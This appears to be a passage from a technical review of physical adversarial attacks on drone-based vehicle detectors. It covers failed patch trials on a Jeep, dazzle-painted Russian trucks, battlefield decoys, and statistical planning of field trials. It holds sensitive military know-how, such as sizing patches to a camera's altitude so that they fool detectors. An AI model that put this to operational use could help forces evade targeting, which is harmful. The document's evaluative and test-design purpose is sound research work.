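This double counting is easy to miss because each paper looks complete on its own. A reviewer can guard against it by asking for the date and place of every recording. If a paper does not give these, matching frame counts and identical decimals across papers are good warning signs.

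### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues ran their trial on a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and low brush. Their only vehicle was a civilian Jeep Wrangler. A hired photographer followed it with a drone and recorded 22 videos, some with patches in the scene and some without. The drone filmed mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), but in some shots it climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep.

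The conditions were harder than in the street trial. Bright sun caused glare on the Jeep and the buildings, the wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle. The researchers wanted such conditions because they expected many real users to run a lightly adapted detector in places that differ from those in its training pictures.

The team attacked four versions of one detector, Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The others were trained further on satellite pictures, aerial pictures of civilian cars, or drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert. The team made a smaller and a larger patch for each version. For the main tests, they printed two patches on sheets of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. They printed others on office paper, poster paper and fabric.

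During filming, the researchers fixed patches to the Jeep's roof or laid them on the ground along its route. Afterwards they ran all four versions of the detector on every image that contained a patch. This covered both attackers who know the model and attackers who must use a patch made for another one.

Hartnett and colleagues could not find one frame in which a patch worked as intended, and they call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The patches neither caused false detections nor stopped the detector from finding the Jeep. This was true of every printout they tried, whatever the model, size or material.

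The paper reports numbers for its digital results but not for its desert results. The team judged the desert footage by looking at frames and reported no detection rate for the Jeep, with or without a patch. Without the detection rate for the Jeep with no patch, a reader can't calculate an attack success rate. A patch that made the detector miss the Jeep slightly more often would also be easy to overlook in a visual check.

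The clean rate matters here because the detectors were weak. The satellite version reached a mean average precision of 0.05 on its own test pictures, compared with 0.22 for a baseline model from the organisers of the competition that supplied them. The version with no overhead training found almost nothing in overhead test pictures. In the published desert frames, the satellite version labels the Jeep a "haul truck" or a "truck", and in one close view a "building". It also draws boxes around things in the background.

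Judging by eye can also miss effects that Du and colleagues' method would measure. Suppose a patch lowers the Jeep's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The box stays on the screen, and a person comparing frames sees no effect. Du and colleagues would have recorded a ratio of 0.67 and reported a weaker but measurable attack. The desert trial is therefore good evidence that these patches had no obvious effect, but much weaker evidence that they had none at all.

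### Why the desert patches failed

Hartnett and colleagues ran several checks to find the cause. They photographed the printed sheets from close up with a phone, and the detector drew many false boxes on them, as it had in the digital tests. It drew none on a photograph of a white wall. Printing had therefore preserved at least part of the attack. They also digitally pasted a patch into a desert picture, where it worked, so the desert background was not the problem.

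But when they put several printed patches on the Jeep and photographed it with a phone, the false boxes did not appear. The main remaining explanations are the light and the size of the patches in the picture. Hartnett and colleagues think size is the more likely cause, and some arithmetic supports this.

They had designed the patches to cover 160 by 160 or 320 by 320 pixels of a satellite picture 512 pixels square, which is about 10% or 39% of its area. The paper does not describe the drone's lens. If it had the same 84-degree view as the virtual camera in Shrestha and colleagues' city, a 1.2-metre sheet seen from 120 metres would be about 11 pixels wide in most of the videos and fill less than 0.01% of the frame. A patch that stopped working after a 10% change of size in the digital test had little chance of working at a fifteenth of its designed width or less.

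Du and colleagues avoided this problem by pasting each trial pattern into the training pictures at about the size the printed version would appear. This limited the optimiser to blocks of colour large enough for the camera to record. The training pictures also showed the same street or car park as the physical test, from the same height.

| | Street and car park | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three civilian cars | One civilian Jeep |
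| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m, sometimes changing |
| Detector | One YOLOv3, which worked well on clean pictures of both places | Four versions of Faster R-CNN, none trained on the site |
| Pictures used to make the patches | 780 of the street, 500 of the car park | Other datasets |
| Size of patch during design | Its real size in the scene | 160 or 320 pixels wide |
| What the software tried to do | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's total error |
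| How the team measured the result | Average score, frame by frame | By eye |

The source of the training pictures explains only part of the disagreement. One of the desert detectors, and the patches made for it, used pictures of a Humvee that the same drone operator had taken in the California desert for an earlier RAND project. Those patches also failed, even though the scenes were much like the test site. Most of the Humvee pictures were taken from closer range, which again suggests that size was a factor.

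The two teams also had different goals for their patches. Du and colleagues tried to remove the box around the car. Hartnett and colleagues' software raised every kind of error at once, largely by filling the patch with false boxes. They mounted the patch on the Jeep so that it could be carried past many backgrounds. They acknowledge that it makes little sense to put such a patch on a vehicle to hide it, because the false boxes would mark the vehicle's position.

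The RAND team chose the method because Lee and Kolter, who developed it, had shown that its printed patterns could fool a detector in the physical world. But the team mostly left out the method's random transformations. Only one patch used random resizing, and its size varied only between half and twice the original. That range is far too small to cover the reduction in size between the digital test and the view from 120 metres.

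These results do not show that Du and colleagues' patches would have worked on the Jeep. They had trained each patch for one place and one height, and neither team tried the other's patches. The two trials involved different attackers. The street attacker has the detector's weights, knows where the camera will be, and can collect hundreds of pictures from that spot. The desert attacker has the weights of at least one version but only general pictures, and does not allow for the camera's real height.

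A military opponent would probably fall between the two. A crew cannot know which way a drone will come from, but it can learn the usual altitude of the drones over its sector and print a pattern of the right coarseness. It may also be able to test the pattern on captured equipment. Hartnett and colleagues' failure is therefore weak evidence of safety against an opponent who gets the size right.

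One trial could separate most of these causes. It would need a detector that reliably finds the car at the chosen site. On the same day, the testers would film the car's roof from 40, 60 and 120 metres, both bare and covered in turn by three sheets of the same size: a patch designed using pictures of the site, a patch designed at the right size using pictures of other places, and a random pattern. If the patch designed from other places worked about as well as the local one, size would be the main explanation. If only the local patch worked, the attacker would need to know the site.

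Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they had a small budget and used one attack method, and they do not claim that no printed attack could work against an overhead detector. They conclude that such attacks are harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested, and that ordinary camouflage is an easier choice for an opponent. Their evidence supports the first conclusion, but the second rests on judgement because they did not test ordinary camouflage on the Jeep.

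### Ground sheets, heat and clothing

Researchers have since worked on some of the weaknesses that these trials exposed. Woo and Lee describe a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that adjusts a patch during design so that the pasted version looks more like the printed one in a photograph. They also describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues of patches placed in the background of an aerial scene. Li and colleagues looked for the best trade-off between attack strength and sheet area, which matters to a crew that has to carry and lay the sheet.

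Background patches should be printed and tested separately. In Lian and colleagues' digital tests, a patch beside an aircraft worked better than one on top of it against several newer detectors. In Du and colleagues' street trial, the strips also lay beside the target, and they became much less effective outdoors. A single large sheet might be less sensitive to its exact position than three narrow strips, but the street trial does not show whether it is.

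Patterns can also work in thermal images. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes clothing by Zhu and colleagues that contains aerogel, a very light insulating material. The insulation forms a pattern of warm and cool areas, similar to a QR code, which can fool thermal detectors even while the wearer moves. A pattern on a vehicle would also have to keep working while the engine, exhaust and tracks heat up at different rates.

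The Fraunhofer researchers presented their own work on visible camouflage for people at a military communications conference in May 2026. Their software generates patterns from a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells by assigning each spot to the nearest of a set of seed points. The software moves 256 of these points but keeps to a fixed set of camouflage colours, such as woodland or desert tones. The result resembles the angular "splinter" patterns that some armies have used, so it would attract less attention than a typical adversarial patch.

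The patterns were tested only on a computer. The detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 on rendered people whose clothes carried an unoptimised pattern, and between 0.26 and 0.29 when the clothes carried optimised patterns in the same colours. When pasted as plain patches onto people in ordinary photographs, the optimised patterns reduced average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than unoptimised ones did. The clothing covered far more of each person than the patches did, which probably explains most of the difference.

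Each comparison used a control in the same colours, which Du and colleagues' printed trial lacked. The patterns also worked on newer versions of YOLO that the researchers had not used to design them, with an average fall of about 0.37, but only 0.18 on the most resistant model.

Printing could still remove much of the effect. When the researchers kept the shapes but swapped one set of camouflage colours for another, the attack largely disappeared, and it tolerated only limited changes to a single colour. Shrestha and colleagues' printer reproduced most colours with a clearly visible error, and uniforms also fade, get wet and pick up mud. The Fraunhofer researchers leave colour calibration and tests on real fabric to later work and do not claim that their patterns would hide a soldier from a real camera.

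Military vehicles raise similar doubts. The printed trials above used model vehicles, ordinary cars and a civilian Jeep, with detectors that anyone can download or train. A car's smooth, almost flat roof holds a sheet of paper well. A tank has hatches, a turret that turns and equipment tied to the outside, so the same sheet would bend, break up or be hidden from many angles. Dirt and heat would damage it further. However, a truck's canvas cover has a much larger flat area than any of these cars, and a larger pattern would stay visible to a camera from farther away.

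## Camouflage paint and decoys in war

Armies at war have been trying out patterns on real military trucks. At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in two designs, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The markings cover most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres, and may be just white paint over the usual dark green.

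*Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's 4 June report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), linked the paint to Ukrainian drones. Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front. The designs resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make U-boat crews misjudge a ship's course and speed. The paint on the trucks is probably meant to confuse software.

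### Why stripes might work

Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports how Geert De Cubber, an autonomous systems specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained the tactic to RFE/RL. A detector learns to associate shapes, textures, markings and colours with a class of vehicle. Russian vehicles often share camouflage and markings, so a detector can come to rely on them. Stripes hide some of these cues and add others that were not in its training images. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like those images.

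This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is. A striped truck still has its cab, wheels and shadow, and a detector that relies mainly on those may find it as easily as before.

The closest measurements come from tests of ordinary military camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes. They tested it on 303 photographs of real vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The detector did substantially worse on these than on uncamouflaged vehicles, even though nobody had optimised the camouflage against it.

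These were mostly close-up photographs from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar classes apart, such as Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks. That matters a great deal if one belongs to a friendly army, but a drone that attacks anything it recognises as a tank would strike either. The study therefore shows that unfamiliar coverings can confuse a detector of military vehicles, but not that they would hide a truck from a drone overhead.

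### How long one pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life", according to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, a note from his research group, the UT Radionavigation Laboratory. Developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, the other side would change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukrainian developers keep adapting.

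The protection a new pattern gives depends on how quickly the detector's developers respond. Work by Stein and colleagues suggests that developers may not have to wait for thousands of real photographs. Stein's team used image-editing models to add camouflage to their existing training pictures, then retrained the detector on the real and edited pictures together. Its mean average precision (mAP) rose by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting. Training with black bars drawn over the vehicles helped less, so the detector seems to have learned something about how camouflage looks as well as how to cope with hidden parts.

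The method worked less well on multi-spectral camouflage, which is rare in the pictures that image editors are trained on. Even after the researchers adapted an editor with 14 pairs of example images, the gain was only 4.4 points. They did not test dazzle paint. Stripes are easy to describe to an image editor, but it might need real examples to produce an unusual swirl.

Retraining is only part of the delay. Someone also has to notice the new pattern, label pictures of it, check the new model and load it onto the drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that developers gain very little for a great deal of effort if an update takes six months and the opponent changes the vehicle's appearance the next day.

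Vivid stripes could also make a truck easier to find than if its crew had left it green. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to recognize the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

### The search, the final approach and the operator

Whether stripes protect a truck depends on which part of the attack relies on the detector. Newdick thinks the stripes are meant for the search, when software looks for trucks on its own, rather than for the final approach. Once an operator has chosen a truck, the drone may only need to follow that patch of the image, which it can do without recognising a truck. Bold stripes might make the patch easier to follow.

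Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) that painted stripes will not stop his units from burning Russian trucks. He gives no hit rates and has an obvious interest in discouraging the other side. Even if he is right, the stripes could still make a detector miss trucks during the search, leaving his pilots to find them by eye.

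A human operator is a better safeguard against false targets than against missed ones. Operators of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine began using in spring 2026, can confirm or adjust targets that onboard software may already have identified. If the software draws a box around a shed, the operator can reject it. But if it draws no box around a striped truck, the operator will find the truck only by watching the video. One person can supervise several Hornets at once, which leaves less time to watch the video from each.

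The stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people. Newdick therefore expects the paint to be useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, even through a camera. The paint may also have no effect on thermal cameras. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says its effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

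### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried a similar idea on aircraft. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images of their targets. Around the same time, Ukraine began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared seeker that forms images.

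The article presents remarks by Moore as confirmation. Moore called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" and said they give "a lot of computer vision models" difficulty in recognising a plane. This is a knowledgeable official's view of how such models behave, but the quoted remarks include no test results and do not identify a missile that missed a bomber because of tyres. A seeker that matches stored images may also work differently from a trained object detector, so something that confuses one may not confuse the other.

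At the same base, Russian forces painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac beside the real ones. Unlike the tyres, which made real bombers look less like bombers, the outlines gave an attacker false targets. An outline has no height and gives off no engine heat, so it should work best against an ordinary camera looking almost straight down. It is unclear whether any Ukrainian weapon has struck an outline because the weapon's software mistook it for an aircraft.

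### Dummy weapons

Decoys are used much more widely. According to the Kyiv Post, the Ukrainian company Metinvest makes copies of advanced weapons from scrap, and Russian operators have fired artillery shells, drones and missiles at them. UNITED24 Media describes Russian inflatable fighter jets and fake T-72 tanks, as well as mock Starlink terminals that draw fire away from real communications equipment.

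Many decoys imitate more than a shape. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes dummies of wood and metal with rotating antennas and radio emitters. Others contain heat sources. The manufacturer Inflatech mounts inflatable decoys on small tracked platforms and weaves metallic fibres into them to imitate heat and radar signatures. The Kyiv Post writes that these signatures could fool even the most sophisticated enemy, but gives no measurements.

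Finabel (2025), an organisation of European land forces, names realism, placement and cost as the main factors in a decoy's success. How realistic a decoy has to be depends on how closely the opponent can look. According to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, an inflatable gun barrel needs support rods, which cast shadows, and plastic does not reflect light as steel does. An analyst might notice these signs of a dummy in a sharp close-up. But if each pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground, a 5-centimetre rod is narrower than a pixel, and both the analyst and the detector may miss it.

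Published accounts contain much better evidence that decoys fool people than that they fool software. The Kyiv Post describes deceived operators. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, explains how Ukrainian crews stay near their fake Patriot air defence batteries, move the dummy radars and launchers around, and tend to them after a strike, which gives Russian forces false confidence that they have hit something real. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot tell whether a launcher has moved since yesterday, so this work makes sense mainly against human analysts or software that compares pictures over time.

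A strike on a decoy may not have begun with a camera. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which soldiers combined inflatables with false transmissions. Receivers can locate the source of such a signal. If artillery then fires at the spot, the inflatable may have helped to convince an observer, or the radio signal may have been enough on its own.

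### A controlled trial with human observers

The Czech University of Defence compared decoys with real equipment in a 2025 field trial, reported by Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*. The team placed six objects on a training range. Two were decoy mortars, one with a black plastic tube for a barrel, 180 metres from the observers, and one made of logs, at 360 metres. The real objects included a command vehicle under a net at 230 metres and a mortar covered with grass at 310 metres.

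The 23 observers were military students who did not know where the objects were. They started with the naked eye, then chose the order in which to use binoculars, a spotting scope, a thermal scope, a small drone and other equipment, with up to three minutes for each. They recorded what they thought each object was, how far away it was and how confident they felt. The researchers counted missed targets and false ones. The test used no automated detector, and a person flew the drone.

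The net and the grass were at different distances and against different backgrounds, so it is hard to separate the effect of each kind of concealment from that of distance and terrain. The sensors are also hard to compare, because the observers most often used the drone last, after searching the same ground with other equipment. The evaluator who flew the drone may also have known where to look.

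Decoy trials also need careful scoring. A high detection rate is a bad result for a hidden mortar but a good one for a dummy, if observers think the dummy is real. An observer who writes "decoy" on the form has detected the dummy but recognized it as a fake.

Testers could use the same range to test detection software. They would fly a fixed route over real and dummy mortars, swap the real mortars with the dummies, fly the route again, and then run the detector on both recordings.

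### Why patch tests miss these methods

RAND describes a well-known adversarial attack in which a special pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a model classify it as a rifle. A person would still see a turtle, whereas a good dummy tank looks like a tank to both the person and the model, and its builder doesn't need access to the model.

| | Optimised patch | Unfamiliar paint | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
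| What the maker needs to know | The model's weights, or a good substitute model | Roughly what the training pictures look like | What the real target looks like |
| Why the detector may fail | The pattern exploits the way the model processes images | The vehicle differs from the training pictures | The object resembles the training pictures |
| What a person sees | A vehicle with a strange sheet on it | A conspicuous vehicle | Possibly a real target |

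A test limited to optimised patches can miss a weakness to paint because the software designs patterns only for the areas the tester chooses. If the tester chooses only a sheet on the roof, the test will not cover stripes on the doors and wheels. A detector trained to withstand roof patches might still fail to recognise a striped truck.

Reporting only net success, which is the attack's success minus the effect of an unoptimised control, can also hide a detector's weakness to dazzle paint. Dazzle paint is itself an unoptimised pattern, so the subtraction removes the effect its users hope for.

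A patch test also provides very little information about how a detector handles decoys, because its pictures contain none. A detector could find every patched truck and still mark every plywood tank as a target. If a person has to approve each strike, testers need to show that person the decoys too, because a convincing one may fool both the detector and the person.

### What wartime observation can show

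Photographs from the war are good evidence of what an opponent can do in practice. The striped trucks show that Russian units had the paint, time and permission to cover large vehicles, and were willing to make them conspicuous. The widespread use of decoys in Ukraine shows that armies can supply and move them under fire. Laboratory trials of a printed patch don't provide comparable evidence that soldiers would use it.

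Photographs do not show whether a method works, and none of the accounts of the striped trucks gives a hit rate. Even a hit rate could mislead, because units do not choose at random which trucks to paint. Suppose that paint makes no difference, and that drones hit 30% of trucks on roads near the front and 5% of those farther back. If a force sends most of its striped trucks along the rear roads, those trucks could still have a lower hit rate than the others.

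| | Near the front | Farther back | All trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trucks hit | 180 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Striped trucks hit | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10 of 100 (10%) |

In these invented figures, drones hit striped trucks half as often as plain ones even though the paint has no effect. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the paint worked. A fair comparison would require plain and striped trucks on the same roads, at the same times and facing the same drones.

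Detection failures also tend to go unrecorded. If a drone's software misses a striped truck, its operators may never know that the truck was there, but if the drone hits the truck, they have a video to publish. Published footage can therefore make paint look useless even if it often works. Decoys can look more effective than they are, because their owners can count the strikes they attract but may not know how many drones passed over without reacting.

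The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drone shows strikes on artillery and rocket launchers but none on camouflaged targets. Camouflage may have hidden those targets from the software, but the operators may also have chosen easier targets, or Russia may not have published videos of strikes on camouflaged ones.

Both armies have reasons to mislead. If stripes worked, Ukraine would want Russia to believe they didn't, and if they failed, Ukraine might say nothing so that Russian crews kept painting them. Russia can report a destroyed dummy as a destroyed launcher, and Ukraine can claim that a launcher it lost was a dummy. Companies that make decoys also have a commercial reason to exaggerate how well the decoys work.

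It is often unclear whether a detector was involved. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet-3 really was. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet may be able to find and strike targets by itself, but Brave1's spokesperson says that a human always authorises the strike. In July 2026, UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* described battlefield drones as still flown by remote human operators. Without knowing which drone flew, which software version it ran and what the operator did, an outside reader cannot tell whether a strike on a dummy was the model's mistake or a person's.

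The force operating the drones can learn much more from its own records. It can run the detector again on video from every flight, including those that hit nothing, and record its score for each striped truck. To find the trucks that the detector missed, the force would need another source, such as a person who watches all the footage or a satellite picture taken at about the same time. Otherwise the analysis would leave out the trucks the paint hid best.

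## How many physical trials a claim needs

A planned trial avoids the gaps in wartime footage, because the testers know which vehicles are in view and record every run, including the ones in which nothing happens. But full-size trials are expensive, so the published ones have few runs. If a printed pattern fails in all of them, it may be harmless, or it may work fairly often and have failed those few times by chance.

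### The bound after zero successes

Suppose an attack hides a vehicle with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails in all *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher rate, *n* straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues used this formula for their decals on model vehicles. The decals failed in all 21 pairs of photographs at the right altitudes, so the bound is 0.133.

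The simulated rate used for comparison is 0.121, which is below the bound, so the photographs don't exclude it. At a true rate of 0.121, a tester would see 21 straight failures about 7% of the time. Three more failures would have excluded the simulated rate.

However, 0.121 may be the wrong rate to compare against, because the paper does not say which model it describes. The detector used on the photographs was RetinaNet, whose simulated rate over all angles was 0.051. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen a third of the time, and a tester would need 58 straight failures to rule the rate out.

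The textbook formula for a margin of error does not work after zero successes. It multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, so the margin is zero however few the runs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in emergency medicine that recommends exact binomial intervals for this reason. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, has the same problem, because resampling 21 failures produces only failures.

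Surgeons face this question when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/*n* as the upper limit on that risk, where *n* is the number of trials and is larger than 30. The formula is easy to calculate in the field and errs slightly on the cautious side. It doesn't work for small samples, and with two runs it gives a limit of 150%.

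### Pairs, poses and vehicles

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. The 21 pairs came from seven camera poses and two vehicles. If a decal fails from one pose because glare washes it out, it will probably fail in the next photograph from that pose too, so the second photograph adds little information.

| What the tester counts | Number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of photographs | 21 | 0.133 |
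| Camera poses | 7 | 0.35 |
| Vehicles | 2 | 0.78 |

The right row depends on what the claim covers. The pose is the natural unit for a claim about these two models seen from new positions, but for a claim about vehicles in general, the unit is the vehicle. Two failures are then still consistent with a success rate above 75%.

Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between. If each pose has *m* pairs, and *r* measures how alike their outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, then *n* pairs are worth about

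$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With three pairs per pose and *r* = 0.5, the 21 pairs are equivalent to between 10 and 11 independent pairs, and the bound is about 0.25. A tester can't estimate *r* from 21 identical outcomes, so they have to assume a value or use the worst case, which is to count poses instead of pairs.

Video makes the problem much worse. Du and colleagues filmed 5,783 frames of three cars with printed patterns. Had the detector found the car in every frame, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 0.05% if each frame counted as a trial, but 63% if each car did.

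Their actual results varied widely from car to car. The roof patch left the three cars in the car park with 21%, 51% and 75% of their normal scores. The mean is 49%, but the usual 95% interval for three measurements runs from below zero to 116%, which includes both a perfect attack (0%) and one that does nothing (100%). Differences in light may explain some of the spread, but more frames of the same three cars would not have narrowed it.

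The bootstrap also can't make up for having too few vehicles, even when there are successes to resample. Shrestha and colleagues resampled the three vehicles in their simulation, and one resample in nine consists of a single vehicle drawn three times. Their 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles. They warn that an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that an effect is absent.

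Each pattern also counts as one unit in the sample. A trial with one printed sheet tests one design, and an opponent can get a different one by running the optimiser again. To support a claim about roof patches in general, the testers have to print and test several designs.

### Sample sizes

The same calculation can be solved for the number of independent runs to plan. The table includes trials in which the attack succeeds once or twice, because one success shouldn't make a whole trial worthless.

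| Claim at 95% confidence | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack works in under 20% of runs | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to fix the number of runs and the number of successful attacks they will allow before they start. Suppose they plan 59 runs, see one successful attack, extend the trial to 93 runs, see a second and extend it again to 124. If the attack's true success rate is exactly 5%, this procedure would wrongly certify the detector about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

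The smallest trial, at 59 runs, is also likely to fail some detectors that meet the authority's standard. If an attack works 2% of the time, a detector has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 runs without a successful attack. A trial of 181 runs that allows up to four successful attacks supports the same claim and raises the detector's chance of passing to about 70%.

This also explains why Shrestha and colleagues ask for around a hundred pairs to distinguish 0.121 from zero, even though 24 straight failures would be enough. With a hundred pairs, the attack could succeed up to six times and the result would still exclude 0.121.

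All these figures include only runs in which the detector finds the vehicle without the attack. If the detector finds 60% of trucks in fog, a tester who wants 59 usable runs in fog should plan about 99.

### A worked trial plan

The following plan is invented. An authority wants to know whether a printed roof sheet can hide trucks from a drone's detector. The testers vary four things:

| Factor | Settings |
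|---|---|
| Range to the vehicle | 50, 100, 200 and 400 m |
| Nadir angle | 0°, 20°, 40° and 60° |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, fog |
| Vehicle | Canvas-covered truck, box truck, pickup |

That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Each needs a clean run, a run with a size-matched control and a run with the attack, for a total of 432 runs. At 24 runs a day, testing takes 18 days, provided that there is fog when the testers need it. They should fly the three runs for each combination close together and in random order, so that changes in the light don't always favour the same type of run.

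Suppose the detector finds every truck in the clean runs and the attack never works. The conclusion depends on the claim:

| Claim | Independent units | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 144 cells | 144 runs | 2.1% |
| One range and angle, any weather or vehicle | 9 runs | 28% |
| One cell | 1 run | 95% |
| Trucks in general | 3 vehicles | 63% |

The low average in the first row can hide a single approach from which the attack usually works. A bound that holds for all 16 combinations of range and angle at once must allow for 16 chances to be wrong. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them raises the bound for each combination from 28% to 47%. Improving the result in the last row requires testing more trucks, because extra passes over these three won't help.

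For claims about weather, the independent unit is the day. At 24 runs a day the testers cover eight cells, so the 48 fog cells take six foggy days. A claim about fog in general therefore has six units instead of 48, and the upper bound after no successes is 39% instead of 6%. The testers should also mix ranges, angles and vehicles each day, so that one unusually thick fog doesn't affect every flight at the same range.

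The control runs matter once the attack starts to succeed. Suppose only the attack hides the truck in 12% of matched pairs, and only the control does in 2%. The testers need about 108 usable pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The full plan has 144 pairs, so it can lose about 36 to fog and still have enough.

Few authorities would pay for the full test. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the standard remedy in defence testing, which is to choose test events that cover the variables efficiently. Here the testers could fly three cells instead of nine at each combination of range and angle, with each vehicle and each kind of weather appearing once. That leaves 48 cells and 144 runs. They could still estimate each factor's average effect, but they could easily miss a sheet that works only on the box truck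 in fog. If the attack never succeeds, the upper bound on its average success rate rises from 2.1% to about 6%.

### Letting simulation choose the cells

Digital and simulated results can show where flying is most worthwhile. In the simulated city, the decal worked best from low altitude and almost straight above. The testers might therefore mark the 36 cells at the two shortest ranges and the two steepest views as "likely", and the other 108 as "unlikely". Digital tests can also narrow down which patterns to print, but the testers should print more than the digital winner, because on the side street the strips won in stored pictures and lost outdoors.

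If the testers fly only the likely cells, they will overstate the attack's average success and learn nothing about the simulator's mistakes elsewhere. A better plan is to fly all 36 likely cells and a random 36 of the 108 unlikely ones. Say the attack works in 18 of the first group and 2 of the second. The raw rate is 20 out of 72, or 28%. But each unlikely cell the testers flew stands for three, so the estimate for the whole plan is

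$$\frac{18+3\times 2}{144}=17\%$$

The random flights are also the only way to check whether the cells labelled "unlikely" really are. If the attack had worked in 10 of those 36 cells, the testers would know that the simulator had led them to test in the wrong places.

Picking the cells with the highest simulated rates can also mislead a tester. Some of those rates are high partly by luck, because the simulation used few views or few vehicles. The real rates in those cells will tend to be lower even if the simulator is accurate on average, and the tester could mistake the drop for an effect of printing.

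Robotics researchers have automated the choice of which trials to run. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three tasks while varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. Their software starts with a random set of trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the score under untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most, adds the result and repeats. They ran 2,331 real trials to check the method. When limited to 100 trials, it typically saved 20 to 40 compared with random choice.

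The same loop could choose flights, with range, angle and light as the factors. The arm was scored on a scale from failure to full success, which gives a model more information than a yes or no, so testers of detectors would do better to give the model the detector's confidence score. Because the loop wouldn't pick flights at random, a plain average of their results would be biased.

### Adding simulated runs to real ones

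Simulated runs can also sharpen the estimate itself. The testers draw a large set of conditions at random, simulate all of them, and fly a random few for real. For those few they have both results, which show how far off the simulator is. The estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\right)$$

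Here $y_i$ is the result of a real flight, $f_i$ is the simulated result for the same conditions, and $f_j$ are the results of *N* further simulated runs. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the simulator. With λ = 1 the estimate is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the real flights. The older method of control variates chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

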